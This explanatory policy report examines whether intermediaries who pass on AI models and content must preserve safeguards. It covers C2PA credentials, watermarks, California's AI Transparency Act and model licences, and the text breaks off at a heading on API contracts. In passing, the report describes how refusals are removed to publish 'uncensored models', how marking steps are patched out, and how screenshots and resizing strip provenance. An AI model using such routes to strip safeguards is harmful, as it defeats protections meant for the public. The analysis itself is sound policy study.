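# Duties to preserve safeguards when AI models and their outputs are redistributed

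## The safeguards that pass downstream, and how they are lost

Most people who use an AI model or see its output never deal with the company that developed it. They use the model inside somebody else's app, download it from a site that hosts other people's models, or see its pictures on social media. Anyone who passes a model or its output along between the developer and the final user or viewer is an *intermediary*. Developers attach *safeguards* to models and outputs to limit harm, and intermediaries can keep, lose or remove them. People disagree about who should have to keep them, and that disagreement depends a good deal on what the safeguards physically are and where they are located.

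*Provenance marks* are machine-readable signs that AI made or altered a piece of content. *Use restrictions* are licence or contract terms that forbid specific uses of a model, such as weapons development. *Safety tuning* trains a model, after its main training run, to refuse harmful requests.

There are four kinds of intermediary. A *fine-tuner* trains an existing model further and releases or uses the result. An *API wrapper* is a product that sends its users' requests to another company's model through that company's programming interface (API). A *model host*, such as Hugging Face or Ollama, distributes model files. A *platform*, such as a social media, video, messaging or search service, distributes content. They handle different safeguards, because a platform passes on millions of AI images without handling a model, while a model host stores the model but sees almost nothing of what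 people make with it. One company can fill several roles. Meta, for example, develops models and runs Instagram.

### How a Content Credential works

The main industry standard for provenance marks, known publicly as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The coalition's steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A credential is metadata, stored in the file alongside the picture rather than in the picture itself.

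The technical name for one credential is a manifest. As C2PA (2025) describes it, a manifest has three components: assertions, a claim and a claim signature. When an image generator produces a picture, its software builds them roughly in this order:

1. It writes the assertions, which are statements about the file. Every manifest needs at least two. An actions assertion records what happened to the file ("created", "edited"), and a field in it identifies AI as the source where that applies. A hard binding assertion ties the manifest to this particular file.
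2. For the hard binding, the software runs the file's bytes through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length. Call the bytes *b* and the string *H(b)*. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different string. The calculation skips the stretch of the file that holds the manifest.
3. It lists the assertions in the claim, along with a hash of each.
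4. It signs the claim with a private key and adds a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches for the holder of that key.
5. It embeds the whole manifest in the file.

The signer here is the tool or its maker. The person who typed the prompt does not appear unless somebody adds an identity statement through a separate extension.

A verifier finds the manifest, checks the signature against the claim, and follows the certificate up to an authority on a list of trusted authorities. It then recomputes the hash of each assertion and of the file. For received bytes *b′*, the file check passes only when *H(b′)* equals the recorded hash *H(b)*. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, grades manifests as Well-Formed, Valid or Trusted, in increasing order of strictness. If the file hash doesn't match, either somebody changed the file or the verifier found the wrong manifest.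 The verifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must reject the manifest in both.

A file that passes all of these checks carries statements from a recognised tool about exactly these bytes, but the statements may still be false. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, stresses in its guidance to publishers that none of the checks examines the picture for signs of AI, because the software only reads what the creator or publisher put there.

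Even the narrower promise has not always held. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analysed version 2.2 of the standard and found that approved verifiers gave conflicting results, accepted manifests signed with certificates already known to be compromised, and could miss alterations in the parts of a file that the hash skips. The standard's next version adopted some of the paper's fixes. These are mostly problems of forgery, where a mark authenticates something it shouldn't. Intermediaries cause a more ordinary problem, the loss of the mark.

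### Why metadata falls off and a watermark may stay

A platform rarely shows the file that a user uploaded. It makes smaller or lower-quality copies to suit different screens and connections. A copy looks the same to a person, but its bytes are different. If the platform's software doesn't copy the manifest, the credential is lost. If it copies the manifest unchanged, the hash in the manifest no longer matches the file, and the verifier rejects it. A screenshot also loses the credential, because the phone or computer saves what is on the display as a new file with no manifest.

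So to preserve a credential when it resizes an image, a platform has to write a new manifest that declares the resizing and names the original as an "ingredient", C2PA's word for an earlier file whose history the new one inherits. Some firms already do this. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes a large content delivery network (a company that stores and serves images for other people's websites) that updates the credential whenever it resizes a picture, but discards any existing credential if the relevant setting is off.

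A watermark is an imperceptible signal in the content itself, in the pixels or the sound, so it goes wherever the content goes, including into a screenshot. Google DeepMind's SynthID is the best-known example. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company would add SynthID to its images alongside Content Credentials metadata, and explained that metadata holds more detail but a watermark lasts longer. Heavy cropping, compression or added noise can still make a watermark unreadable.

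C2PA also uses watermarks to recover lost metadata. The watermark carries an identifier that a verifier can use to fetch the manifest from an online repository. If that fails, the verifier can compute a fingerprint, a summary of what the image looks like, and search the repository for a near match. Because near matches can be wrong, C2PA recommends that a person check the result. Both methods work only if someone has stored the manifest in a repository, and in mid-2025 the World Privacy Forum found that few such repositories existed.

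A text watermark is hidden in the choice of words. A language model writes by giving each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. In the method OpenAI calls textGrain, the system prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities, each favouring different words, that average out to the original ones. A secret key determines which set applies at each step. Someone with the key can later test whether the text follows the pattern more often than it would by chance. The signal is weaker than in images. In OpenAI's test, with the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake, it caught 69.0% of marked text in Spanish and 42.2% in Romanian, before the company strengthened the watermark for languages where detection was weaker. A detector can therefore miss a text watermark even when no intermediary has altered the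 text.

Businesses that build on the model can switch the text watermark on, but OpenAI gives access to the detector only to approved organisations, mainly research institutions. So a company that edits the model's answers before showing them to customers usually cannot check whether the watermark survived.

### Why a missing mark proves nothing

OpenAI runs a public page where anyone can check a file for the company's marks, and it lists reasons the check may find nothing in a file made by one of its own tools. The file may predate the marks or come from a product without them. Uploading or converting the file may have stripped its metadata, and compressing or cropping it may have weakened the watermark. The page also looks only for OpenAI's marks, so it can find nothing in a picture made by another company's model. For these reasons, the tool gives no verdict when it finds no marks.

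A little arithmetic shows how weak the inference is. Take the odds, before checking, that an image is AI-made. Finding no AI mark multiplies those odds by

P(no mark | AI-made) ÷ P(no mark | not AI-made).

Hardly any ordinary photograph carries an AI mark, so the bottom figure is close to 1. The top figure is the share of AI images with no readable mark. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it is 80%. Someone who started at even odds would move to 0.8 to 1, or about a 44% chance that the image is AI-made, which is only slightly below the 50% they started with. A missing mark becomes informative only if nearly all generators mark their output and nearly all intermediaries keep the marks. Making missing marks informative is a large part of what people hope a duty on intermediaries will achieve.

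The standard's supporters disagree about how much missing credentials should count against a file. IPTC hopes that missing credentials will one day be enough to make viewers wary, since cameras and news publishers can sign genuine pictures as well. On whether to distrust media without credentials, C2PA says "Maybe", and adds that nobody should judge a file on that basis alone. C2PA's position is safer for now, because genuine photographs taken with older cameras have no credentials to begin with.

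### What travels with a model, and what stays behind

A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Safety tuning adjusts those numbers rather than adding a separate component, so whoever copies the weights of an *open-weight model* (one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify) also copies the tuning. Further training changes the numbers again, so a fine-tuner who only wants to improve a model's bookkeeping may weaken its refusals without meaning to, and won't know unless they test for it.

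Developers who run their own models also rely on controls outside the weights. Filters, often smaller models, screen requests and answers. Staff and software monitor accounts and can close those that show patterns of misuse. These controls run on the developer's servers and are not included when someone downloads the weights. Text watermarking is also part of the service rather than the weights, because it is applied with a secret key while the system is picking words.

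This is why an API wrapper and an app built on downloaded weights can look identical to a user but work very differently. The wrapper's requests still pass through the developer's servers, where the filters apply and the developer can cut the wrapper off. However, the developer may see only the wrapper's account, not the person behind each request. Resale through another company adds another gap. OpenAI says that watermark coverage for its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud varies by model and type of content, and refers customers to Microsoft for details.

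A use restriction is written in a licence file in the same folder as the model, or in terms that a customer accepts when opening an account, not in the model's weights. The model runs just as well without the file. A restriction can bind the next recipient only if somebody passes on the text, so some licences contain a *flow-down clause*, which obliges the recipient to impose the same terms on the next recipient.

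The C2PA standard for signed credentials, which are already used for images, also covers AI model files, according to IPTC. A signature can show who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. But fine-tuning changes the file, so checking the hash will show only that the model differs from the original, not whether it still refuses harmful requests.

### Side effect, neglect and deliberate removal

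Safeguards disappear in three ways, and a rule that says "do not strip" treats them very differently.

A *side effect* is the loss of a safeguard through an action taken for another purpose. A platform that shrinks a picture to save bandwidth can invalidate its signature, and a developer who fine-tunes a model on bookkeeping can weaken its refusals. If the rule prohibits only intentional removal, neither has broken it. If it covers any loss, every platform that resizes images is in breach until it rebuilds its software to re-sign them. A verifier can then check whether the signature is valid, but refusals come in degrees and depend on which requests the tester tries, so a results-based duty on fine-tuners would need an agreed test and a threshold.

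*Neglect* is a failure to pass a safeguard on. For example, someone copies the weights to a new page without the licence file, or a website owner never finds the setting that preserves credentials. Neither has stripped anything in the ordinary sense, so a rule that covers these cases has to require intermediaries to preserve safeguards as well as forbid their removal.

*Deliberate removal* is the case most people have in mind and the easiest to forbid, but it is hard to prove because an image whose credential someone removed on purpose looks just like one that lost it in an upload. Deliberate removal can also be legitimate. Metadata can reveal where and when somebody took a photograph, which may endanger a source. C2PA has a procedure for redacting such details, but few tools support it well, so IPTC advises news publishers to strip all existing credentials before publication and re-sign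 the picture with only the information they are willing to vouch for. A ban on all deliberate removal would prohibit publishers from following that advice.

### An image posted and reposted

Suppose someone uses ChatGPT to make a picture of a flooded high street. The file they save has both a signed credential that names OpenAI's tool and a SynthID watermark in the pixels.

They post it on LinkedIn. LinkedIn reads the credential and shows a small "cr" pin on the picture, which viewers can click to see which tool made it. But as IPTC points out, the image that LinkedIn displays has the metadata stripped out. Viewers there are well informed, and the copy in front of them no longer carries the information. (A duty to *disclose* and a duty to *preserve* would come to opposite verdicts on this.)

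A viewer saves that copy, which has lost its credential but probably kept its watermark. The viewer crops out a shop sign, takes a screenshot and posts it on a second platform with a caption about last night's storm. That platform checks for metadata and finds none, so it shows no label unless it can also detect this particular watermark. Even intact marks can go unread because platforms check for different ones. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports a March 2026 test by the publication Indicator in which Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

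A sceptical reader might then upload the screenshot to OpenAI's checking page. If the watermark is still detectable, the page will show that an OpenAI tool probably processed the image, but not how much of it the tool made. If the crop and the compression have destroyed the watermark, the reader gets no answer, even though nobody meant to hide anything.

### A model fine-tuned, compressed and put in an app

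Suppose a developer has tuned an open-weight language model to refuse harmful requests and released it under a licence with use restrictions. The compression step below stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a phone.

| Step | Safety tuning | Use restrictions | Filters and account monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights on a model host | Intact | Licence file sits beside the weights | Stay on the developer's servers |
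| A fine-tuner trains the model on repair manuals and uploads the result | May be weaker; only a test would show | Present if the fine-tuner copied the file | None |
| A hobbyist compresses that version and uploads it again | May have shifted again | Present if both people copied the file | None |
| A company builds it into a home-repair app | Whatever is left | Users see only the app's own terms | Only what the company builds itself |

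By the last row, side effects have affected the tuning twice, and the licence could have been neglected twice. The app company may not know which model it started from, let alone what its licence forbids. The original developer can't see the app's traffic or cut off access by closing an account.

It would be worse if the fine-tuner had removed the refusals on purpose and published the result as an *uncensored model*, even if they had carefully copied the licence file. The page would pass a licence audit, but anyone who tested the model with a harmful request would find the safety tuning gone.

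## The case for a legal duty on everyone who passes models or content on

The picture of the flooded high street lost its credential at the first platform, and the home-repair model may have lost some of its refusals in the first fine-tune. Everyone who received them later got a damaged version they couldn't restore. One response is to require by law that anyone who passes on a model or its output also pass on the safeguards that came with it.

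The strongest case for this duty rests on two claims. The first is that a safeguard reaches the end of a distribution chain only if every holder keeps it, so exempting one holder can waste the efforts of all the others. The second is that keeping a safeguard is a small burden for an intermediary, because the developer has already built it. If both claims are true, there seems to be little reason to let any holder drop a safeguard.

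### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a picture passes through *n* holders, and holder *i* keeps its mark with probability *pᵢ*. If the failures are independent of one another, the chance that the mark survives the whole journey is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If content passes through five holders and each keeps its mark 90% of the time, about 59% of marks survive (0.9⁵). If four of the holders improve to 99% but the fifth keeps only 20%, about 19% survive. For 90% of marks to survive all five holders, each would have to keep about 98%.

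The formula also gives a reason to prefer law to goodwill, because the effect of one holder's care depends on how careful the others are. A holder who switches from dropping every mark to keeping every mark raises survival by 66 percentage points if the other four each keep 90%, but by only 6 points if they each keep half. A company that expects the others to be careless has little reason to spend money on being careful, and the others can reason the same way. A duty that binds them all from the same day avoids this problem. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) quotes a letter from Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, which made the related point that legislation would speed up adoption of the voluntary standards that technology companies were already developing.

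The 59% figure assumes that each holder's losses are independent. If all five holders lose the metadata on the same fragile tenth of files, 90% of files keep it. If each loses it on a different tenth, only half do. If the metadata survives 59% of the time and the picture also has a watermark that independently survives 80% of the time, at least one of them arrives in 92% of cases. One unreliable holder therefore does a lot of damage to signed metadata but a good deal less to a picture that also has a watermark, and a model's refusals have no such backup.

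### California's chain, link by link

The fullest attempt to write this view into law is the California AI Transparency Act. The legislature passed it as SB 942 in 2024, when it covered only developers and their licensees. AB 853 added model hosts, platforms and camera makers in October 2025. The governor signed two further bills, SB 1000 and AB 2713, on 30 September 2026. *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the underlying plan in three steps: label AI-generated content as fake, label content captured by recording devices as real, and require platforms to show the labels.

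In December 2026 the duties are as follows.

| Who | Duty | Size threshold | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio that its system creates or alters | None since 30 September 2026; before that, over 1 million monthly users | 2 August 2026 |
| Licensee | After a notice from the developer, bring the system back into compliance or stop using it | None | 30 September 2026 |
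| Model host | Not knowingly offer a system that fails to place marks | None | 1 January 2027 |
| Large platform | Detect marks, show them, and not knowingly strip them | Over 2 million monthly users | 1 January 2027 |
| Camera maker | Offer users a mark and switch it on by default | None | 1 January 2028, for devices first produced for sale from then on |

The developer's mark, which the statute calls a latent disclosure, must state the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". The whole duty applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible" and does not cover text. Developers must also provide a free public tool for checking their marks or direct people to someone else's. SB 1000 removed the threshold of one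 million users (text in CalMatters, 2026). On a plain reading, a hobbyist who releases an image generator that Californians can download must now include the same mark that Google must.

SB 942 originally bound licensees through the developer. A developer that licensed its system had to require by contract that the licensee keep the system's ability to mark content. If the developer learned that a licensee had disabled the marks, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. A law firm's briefing, Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), described those rules in August as they came into force. They lasted less than two months. SB 1000 replaced them with this procedure:

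1. When it grants a licence, the developer tells the licensee what the Act requires of it.
2. If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours either to terminate the licensee's authorisation or to send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice must repair the system or stop using and distributing it, copies and modified versions included. It has 96 hours to report back which of these it did.
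4. If no report comes, or the licensee has done neither, the developer reports it to the state's Attorney General.

The developer has no duty to monitor its licensees, so the procedure starts only when a breach comes to its attention.

Knowledge matters even more for model hosts. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), a host is any website or app that makes a generative system's source code or weights available for download to Californians. A host may not "knowingly make available" a system that doesn't place the required marks. The Act doesn't define "knowingly" or require hosts to test systems. A host can't be sure from a file of weights whether the model's pictures will be marked, so the ban will probably affect hosts mainly after somebody complains.

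The rules are different for large platforms, which include social media, file-sharing services, search engines and messaging services that let someone reach more than 100 people at once. These companies must look for marks that follow a recognised standard, tell users about them and let users inspect the details. They also may not, "to the extent technically feasible, knowingly strip" such marks. Because a platform has to detect the mark first, it will struggle to claim ignorance if its own software then removes it. A company in LinkedIn's position, which reads a credential and displays a copy without it, appears to risk liability even if the loss is a side effect of resizing. It could argue that re-signing every resized copy isn't feasible, but at least one large content delivery network already does that. No court has ruled on these questions because the platform rules don't start until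 January.

Camera makers aren't intermediaries, but they carry out the other half of the plan, which is to mark genuine pictures. The committee's staff thought this part would be easier to enforce than the rules for AI developers, because only a limited number of companies make cameras and phones.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for it. For developers, large platforms and camera makers, each day counts as a separate violation, so a breach that lasts a year comes to about $1.8 million. That daily rule doesn't cover model hosts, so a host that knowingly leaves a non-compliant model online might owe $5,000 once, unless a court counts every model or every download.

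### What the legislature took out, and why

AB 853 began as a stricter bill. The drafts in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) show that in spring 2025 the bill would have required platforms to keep any provenance data they received. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that this could include personal details, and suggested limiting the rule to data about the device or system. By July the bill prohibited platforms from stripping marks and hosts from offering systems without them, even unknowingly. It counted web browsers and advertising networks as platforms. It also banned anyone from distributing a tool designed mainly to remove marks.

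Amendments on 5 September 2025 added "knowingly" to the duties on hosts and platforms, and "technically feasible" to those on platforms. They dropped browsers, advertising networks and the ban on removal tools, and they limited hosts to sites that offer downloads, whereas the earlier draft covered any site that let Californians use a system. The Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) records that the amendments narrowed the bill but doesn't give a reason for each change. The bill's author agreed to delay the camera rules because critics doubted that the technology was ready. The amendments also moved the start of the whole Act from January to August 2026, which the National Law Review attributes to a wish to match the EU's timetable.

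The loss of the removal-tool clause matters most to the argument for a duty on everyone in the chain. Without it, a service that exists only to remove marks from pictures breaks no rule in the Act, provided it isn't a large platform or a developer.

AB 2713, the 2026 bill on user downloads, began as a concession to a different set of critics, copyright owners. One of the three ways AB 853 gave platforms to let users inspect a mark was to let them download the content with its mark attached. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) reports that the Recording Industry Association of America had joined the opponents by September 2025, and that copyright owners later complained that the download option would encourage piracy. The new bill lets users download the provenance data instead, in a format that they can't easily attach to another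 picture. It also closes a gap in the chain by extending the ban on stripping to content that users download from a platform. The bill tracker GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) page shows that the Assembly gave its final approval by 78 votes to 0, and the changes take effect with the other platform rules in January.

SB 1000 caused a sharper argument over revoking licences. The draft before the Assembly in June 2026 still required developers to terminate the licence of any licensee they knew had broken the rules. GitHub, which hosts software code, objected jointly with Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, so that people can build on shared code without fear of losing it. They proposed requiring developers only to notify downstream users, since the law already directly covered anyone who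 modifies and deploys a system.

Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, rejected this on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software. He argued that permissive licences let distributors add their own terms, and that the best-known share-alike licence, the GPL, already ends automatically when someone violates it. He also noted that GitHub had not named a single system whose distribution the law would prevent. Kühn makes a good case that the two sets of rules are compatible in principle, but he has less of an answer to the practical problem that terminating one person's licence does little about copies already passed to strangers.

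The final text of SB 1000 gave the coalition most of what it wanted, because a developer can now send a notice where it previously had to terminate a license. But the bill also removed the user threshold, so a fine-tuner who publishes an image generator probably counts as a developer and must apply the mark themselves. This makes the law rely less on each holder enforcing the rules against the next and more on each holder's own duty, which is closer to the view it is supposed to embody.

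It also fixed a mismatch between the duties of developers and platforms. Platforms only have to read marks that follow a recognised standard, but SB 942 had required only that developers' marks be "consistent" with one, so a developer could have marked everything in a form that no platform recognised. Marks now have to comply or interoperate with recognised standards. The bill also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1000, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, worried that visible labels lead people to assume anything unlabelled is genuine. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which had sponsored AB 853, objected that a visible label is still the quickest way for an ordinary viewer to learn where a picture came from.

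As of December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged the Act in court. However, courts have blocked two related California statutes on election deepfakes, and a case described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) contests a state law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. Congress could also pre-empt the Act by passing a federal law that overrides it. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that the Trump administration and leading Republicans wanted a pause on state AI laws, but California widened the Act a year later.

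### Holders outside the chain

Even the fullest example leaves out many people who handle content. A website with fewer than two million monthly users, such as a small forum, can strip every mark it receives, and so can a news publisher or a person who takes a screenshot. API wrappers are hard to classify. A company that builds an image app on another firm's model might count as a developer or a licensee, but if it deletes the metadata from each picture before showing it, it hasn't obviously modified the model.

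SB 1000 has a less visible gap for edited content. It excuses developers from marking content that their system has only cropped, resized, converted or brightened. This is sensible for an unmarked photograph, which shouldn't get an AI label because someone adjusted the colours, but other pictures may already have a mark from another generator. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, asked lawmakers to require an updated mark in those cases, with a link back to the original, but the final text doesn't require one.

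The weak-link argument implies that these exemptions sharply reduce how many marks survive. Suppose, for illustration, that a picture passes through five holders. Three are covered by the Act and each keep 98% of marks, while two are exempt and each keep half. Only about 24% of marks would survive all five. TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), two technology trade groups, made a version of this argument against AB 853, saying that a rule for large platforms overlooks the fringe services least likely to follow any standard.

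The best reply is that pictures take different routes. Most people see most content on a handful of very large services, and a picture that goes from a big generator to a big platform may never pass through an exempt holder. The Act could therefore make safeguards much more likely to survive in ordinary viewing. It will do less for pictures that somebody wants to pass off as real, because that person can choose a route that includes an exempt holder, or take a screenshot.

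### Whether keeping a mark is cheap

The industry groups disputed the second claim, about cost, more than the first. The Consumer Technology Association argued that AB 853 came before the tools for compliance were widely available or fully developed, and so risked fixing the technology at its current stage. TechNet and CCIA said that only a few cameras could record provenance, and that strict rules might sideline standards work the companies were already leading. None of these groups gave a cost figure in the passages the committees quote. The only estimate in the analyses comes from the California Department of Justice, which expected to spend about $1 million or less on enforcement, with a staff of two lawyers, an analyst and a legal secretary.

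The objection looks weak for large platforms. The committee's staff noted in 2025 that free code for embedding credentials already existed and that Meta was already using the C2PA standard to label AI content. A platform can satisfy the inspection rule by linking to someone else's website. Writing a new signed manifest for every resized copy takes substantial engineering, but a platform builds that system once and spreads the cost over a very large number of images. The staff also argued that without the law, the work falls to viewers, who each have to find and use a detection tool.

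The objection is much stronger for small publishers of open-weight models. The Build's *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, an engineering blog's critique of the August 2026 draft, points out that anyone who has the weights can patch out the marking step in an afternoon. No mark from such a model is "extraordinarily difficult to remove". Either the words "technically feasible" excuse open-weight models from most of the duty, or the Act makes them unlawful to publish in California. That wording remains in the final law, which now applies to people who can't afford a lawyer to tell them which reading is right.

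Hosts' caution could do further harm. Once the threshold is gone, the ban on knowingly hosting non-compliant systems could cover image, video and audio models from anyone in the world. The Build predicts that a host's lawyers will filter uploads, block Californian visitors or require every uploader to declare compliance, rather than assess models one by one. Requiring a declaration would be tolerable, but blocking would cut off people who had done nothing wrong, over a risk that is fairly small because there is no daily penalty.

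TechNet, which was willing to support SB 1000 if it was amended, had two further complaints. It said the draft made developers police their licensees, and the final text partly addresses this by stating that developers need not monitor anyone. TechNet also wanted an exemption for systems sold to other businesses, because a developer may know nothing about what its customers generate. Lawmakers did not add one, which seems right if the duty is only to place a mark, since a developer can do that without knowing what the picture shows.

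### The Act's silence on safety tuning

The Act protects only one of the three safeguards, the marking step. A fine-tuner can remove every refusal from an image model, upload the result and still comply, as long as they leave the marking step alone. The Act doesn't cover text, so it doesn't apply to an uncensored language model.

The committee analyses give a lot of space to harms that provenance marks do little to prevent. They describe boys using "nudification" apps to make fake nude pictures of classmates, and note that open-source models have made such tools cheaper and easier to get. A provenance mark might help a school establish that a picture is fake, but it wouldn't stop anyone from making the picture, and it does little for a girl whose classmates have already seen it.

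One defence is that lawmakers started with the safeguard that is easiest to check. Another is that the prohibition on hosts could serve as a template, with "does not place disclosures" replaced by wording about deliberately removed refusals. The word "knowingly" might work better there, because hosts have trouble telling whether a model marks its pictures, whereas people who upload uncensored models often say so in the model's name. Such a rule could exempt fine-tuners who weakened a model's refusals by accident.

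The weak-link argument works differently for models, however. Most people who pass a picture along have no interest in removing its mark, but someone who wants an uncensored model can choose where to get it and needs only one host that offers it. If 100 hosts each independently exclude such models with 99% reliability, the chance that none of them has one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and counting hosts beyond California's reach would lower it further. A duty on hosts to preserve refusals would make uncensored models harder to come across by accident, but would do much less to stop people who go looking for them.

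## The case for passing restrictions on by licence and contract

A developer can also write rules into a model's release terms without waiting for legislation. These terms can address text models, refusals and particular uses, none of which California's Act covers. A developer in one country can also attach them to a model that people download in another.

Researchers proposed licences of this kind, known as Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), in 2018. The licences became popular in 2022, when BigScience, an open research collaboration, wrote one for its language model BLOOM and then a general version, OpenRAIL-M, for any developer to use. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion used an adapted version, which also applied to people who fine-tuned the model.

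### What the developer knows

*Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest defence of these licences. Its authors include some of the people who wrote the licences. They think regulation is the best tool for managing a technology's long-term effects, but it leaves a gap in the short term because new models come out every month. A developer can fill that gap with a licence on the day of release, and can set stricter rules than its government does.

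The developer also knows what the model is bad at. A translation system that makes many mistakes is fine for leisure but could be dangerous for medical or legal documents. Its developer can rule out medical use with one sentence in the licence, whereas a general AI statute can't easily account for a single system's error rate.

If someone breaks the terms, the licensor can ask a court for damages or an order to stop. McDuff and colleagues expect some effect even without lawsuits, because companies employ lawyers to check that they comply with their agreements. A licence also gives a cautious developer an option between releasing a model unconditionally and keeping it private. All four developers McDuff and colleagues interviewed had felt torn between those two, but the sample is tiny and all of them had already chosen such a licence.

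The argument from knowledge is strongest for the original model. Once someone has fine-tuned it, the first developer knows less about it than the fine-tuner does. Many people who use these licences also never wrote a list of restrictions for their own model. BigScience wrote its restrictions with BLOOM in mind, and the RAIL Initiative's FAQ, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, explains that the general version is almost the same. If an image model's licence forbids medical advice, the clause was probably copied from another licence rather than added because someone had tested the model on X-rays.

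### How OpenRAIL follows a model

Suppose a laboratory releases a language model under OpenRAIL-M. A fine-tuner adapts it for customer service, and a retailer puts the result in a chatbot. Under the text that BigScience (2022) published, the terms pass down like this:

1. The laboratory lets anyone copy, change and share the model free of charge, except for 13 listed uses. These include harassment, impersonation without consent, and fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights.
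2. The fine-tuner can release the new version under a different licence, even a commercial one. That licence must contain the same restrictions as "an enforceable provision". The fine-tuner must also hand over a copy of the original licence and mark the files they changed.
3. The retailer counts as a distributor too, because the licence treats a hosted service as distribution. It has to require its own users to comply.

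The second step is the flow-down clause, which also applies to a new model trained on the first model's output to behave similarly, a technique called distillation. A company therefore can't escape the terms by copying the model's behaviour instead of its weights.

Soon after the licence came out, the licensing lawyer Kyle Mitchell pointed out in *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) that the fine-tuner must make the restrictions enforceable but has no duty to enforce them. The text also doesn't specify who should be able to enforce them. If the retailer misuses the chatbot, the fine-tuner has a contract with the retailer but little reason to sue a customer. The laboratory may care a great deal about the misuse, but it has never dealt with the retailer.

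One of the licence's 13 restrictions forbids spreading generated content without clearly stating that a machine made it, which amounts to a duty to disclose provenance in a form people can read. RAIL Initiative records that the later Stable Diffusion version dropped this restriction and the one on impersonation, which mentions deepfakes by name. Those two look like the most relevant restrictions for an image generator. A later licence from BigCode, a project that builds models for writing software, added a useful requirement that anyone who shares a modified model keep the original documentation and describe their changes to at least the same standard. If a fine-tuner follows that rule, the next recipient has some record of how the model was changed.

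OpenRAIL-M lists fine-tuning as a permitted use and forbids only harmful applications, so it doesn't protect safety tuning. Someone can train a model to never refuse, publish it with the 13 use restrictions attached, and still comply fully with the licence.

### Licences that mention safeguards

Some large companies have written terms that cover the removal of safeguards as well as the use of models. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) incorporates a separate list of banned uses, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still govern the Gemma models released before Gemma 4, likewise incorporate the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*. NVIDIA put its rule on removal in the main text of its Open Model License, last modified in October 2025.

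| Licence | Does it bind the next recipient? | Does it forbid removing safety tuning? | What ends it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M | Yes. Every later licence must include the use restrictions | No, it forbids only harmful uses | No clause ends it for misuse. The patent rights end if the user sues over patents |
| Llama 4 | Yes. Distributors must supply the agreement, even with a finished product | Yes, if the removal is intentional | Meta may end it for any breach, and the user must then delete the model |
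| Gemma, before Gemma 4 | Yes, with a duty almost identical to OpenRAIL's | Probably. It bans attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters" | Google may end it for any breach, and the user must delete the model and anything derived from it |
| NVIDIA, October 2025 | Partly. The agreement must accompany the original model, but modified versions can have other terms | Yes, unless the user substitutes a similar guardrail | It ends automatically when someone removes a guardrail, or sues over copyright or patents |

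These differences in wording matter to a developer who fine-tunes a model only to improve its bookkeeping and accidentally weakens its safeguards. Meta's policy bars actions "to intentionally circumvent or remove" safety measures, so accidental damage does not breach it. NVIDIA's clause covers anyone who reduces "the efficacy of" a guardrail, whether or not they meant to, so on a literal reading the developer loses all rights to the model without knowing it. But NVIDIA's clause is more flexible than Meta's in letting a hospital that finds the original refusals too strict replace them with ones suited to its work.

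Google's wording is the least clear. The word "filter" usually means software outside the weights, so the ban would not cover safety tuning on that reading. The ban also appears in a list of "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities", so a researcher who removes refusals to study how they work could argue that it doesn't apply. No definition in the policy settles this.

A licence that protects the list of banned uses but ignores the tuning is odd, because developers often base the tuning on that list. The academic survey *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which describes filtering the training data for content that violated the company's usage policies and then training the model to refuse certain requests. Many other developers describe the purpose of such training similarly.

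The last column of the table is relevant to California's dispute over revocation. GitHub and its allies objected that open licences are irrevocable by design. This is true of the copyright permission in OpenRAIL-M. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but a licensor has no obvious way to switch off weights running on someone else's computer. Meta and Google kept the power to terminate, so their own terms already allowed them to do what a revocation rule would have required.

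### Contracts for access to an API

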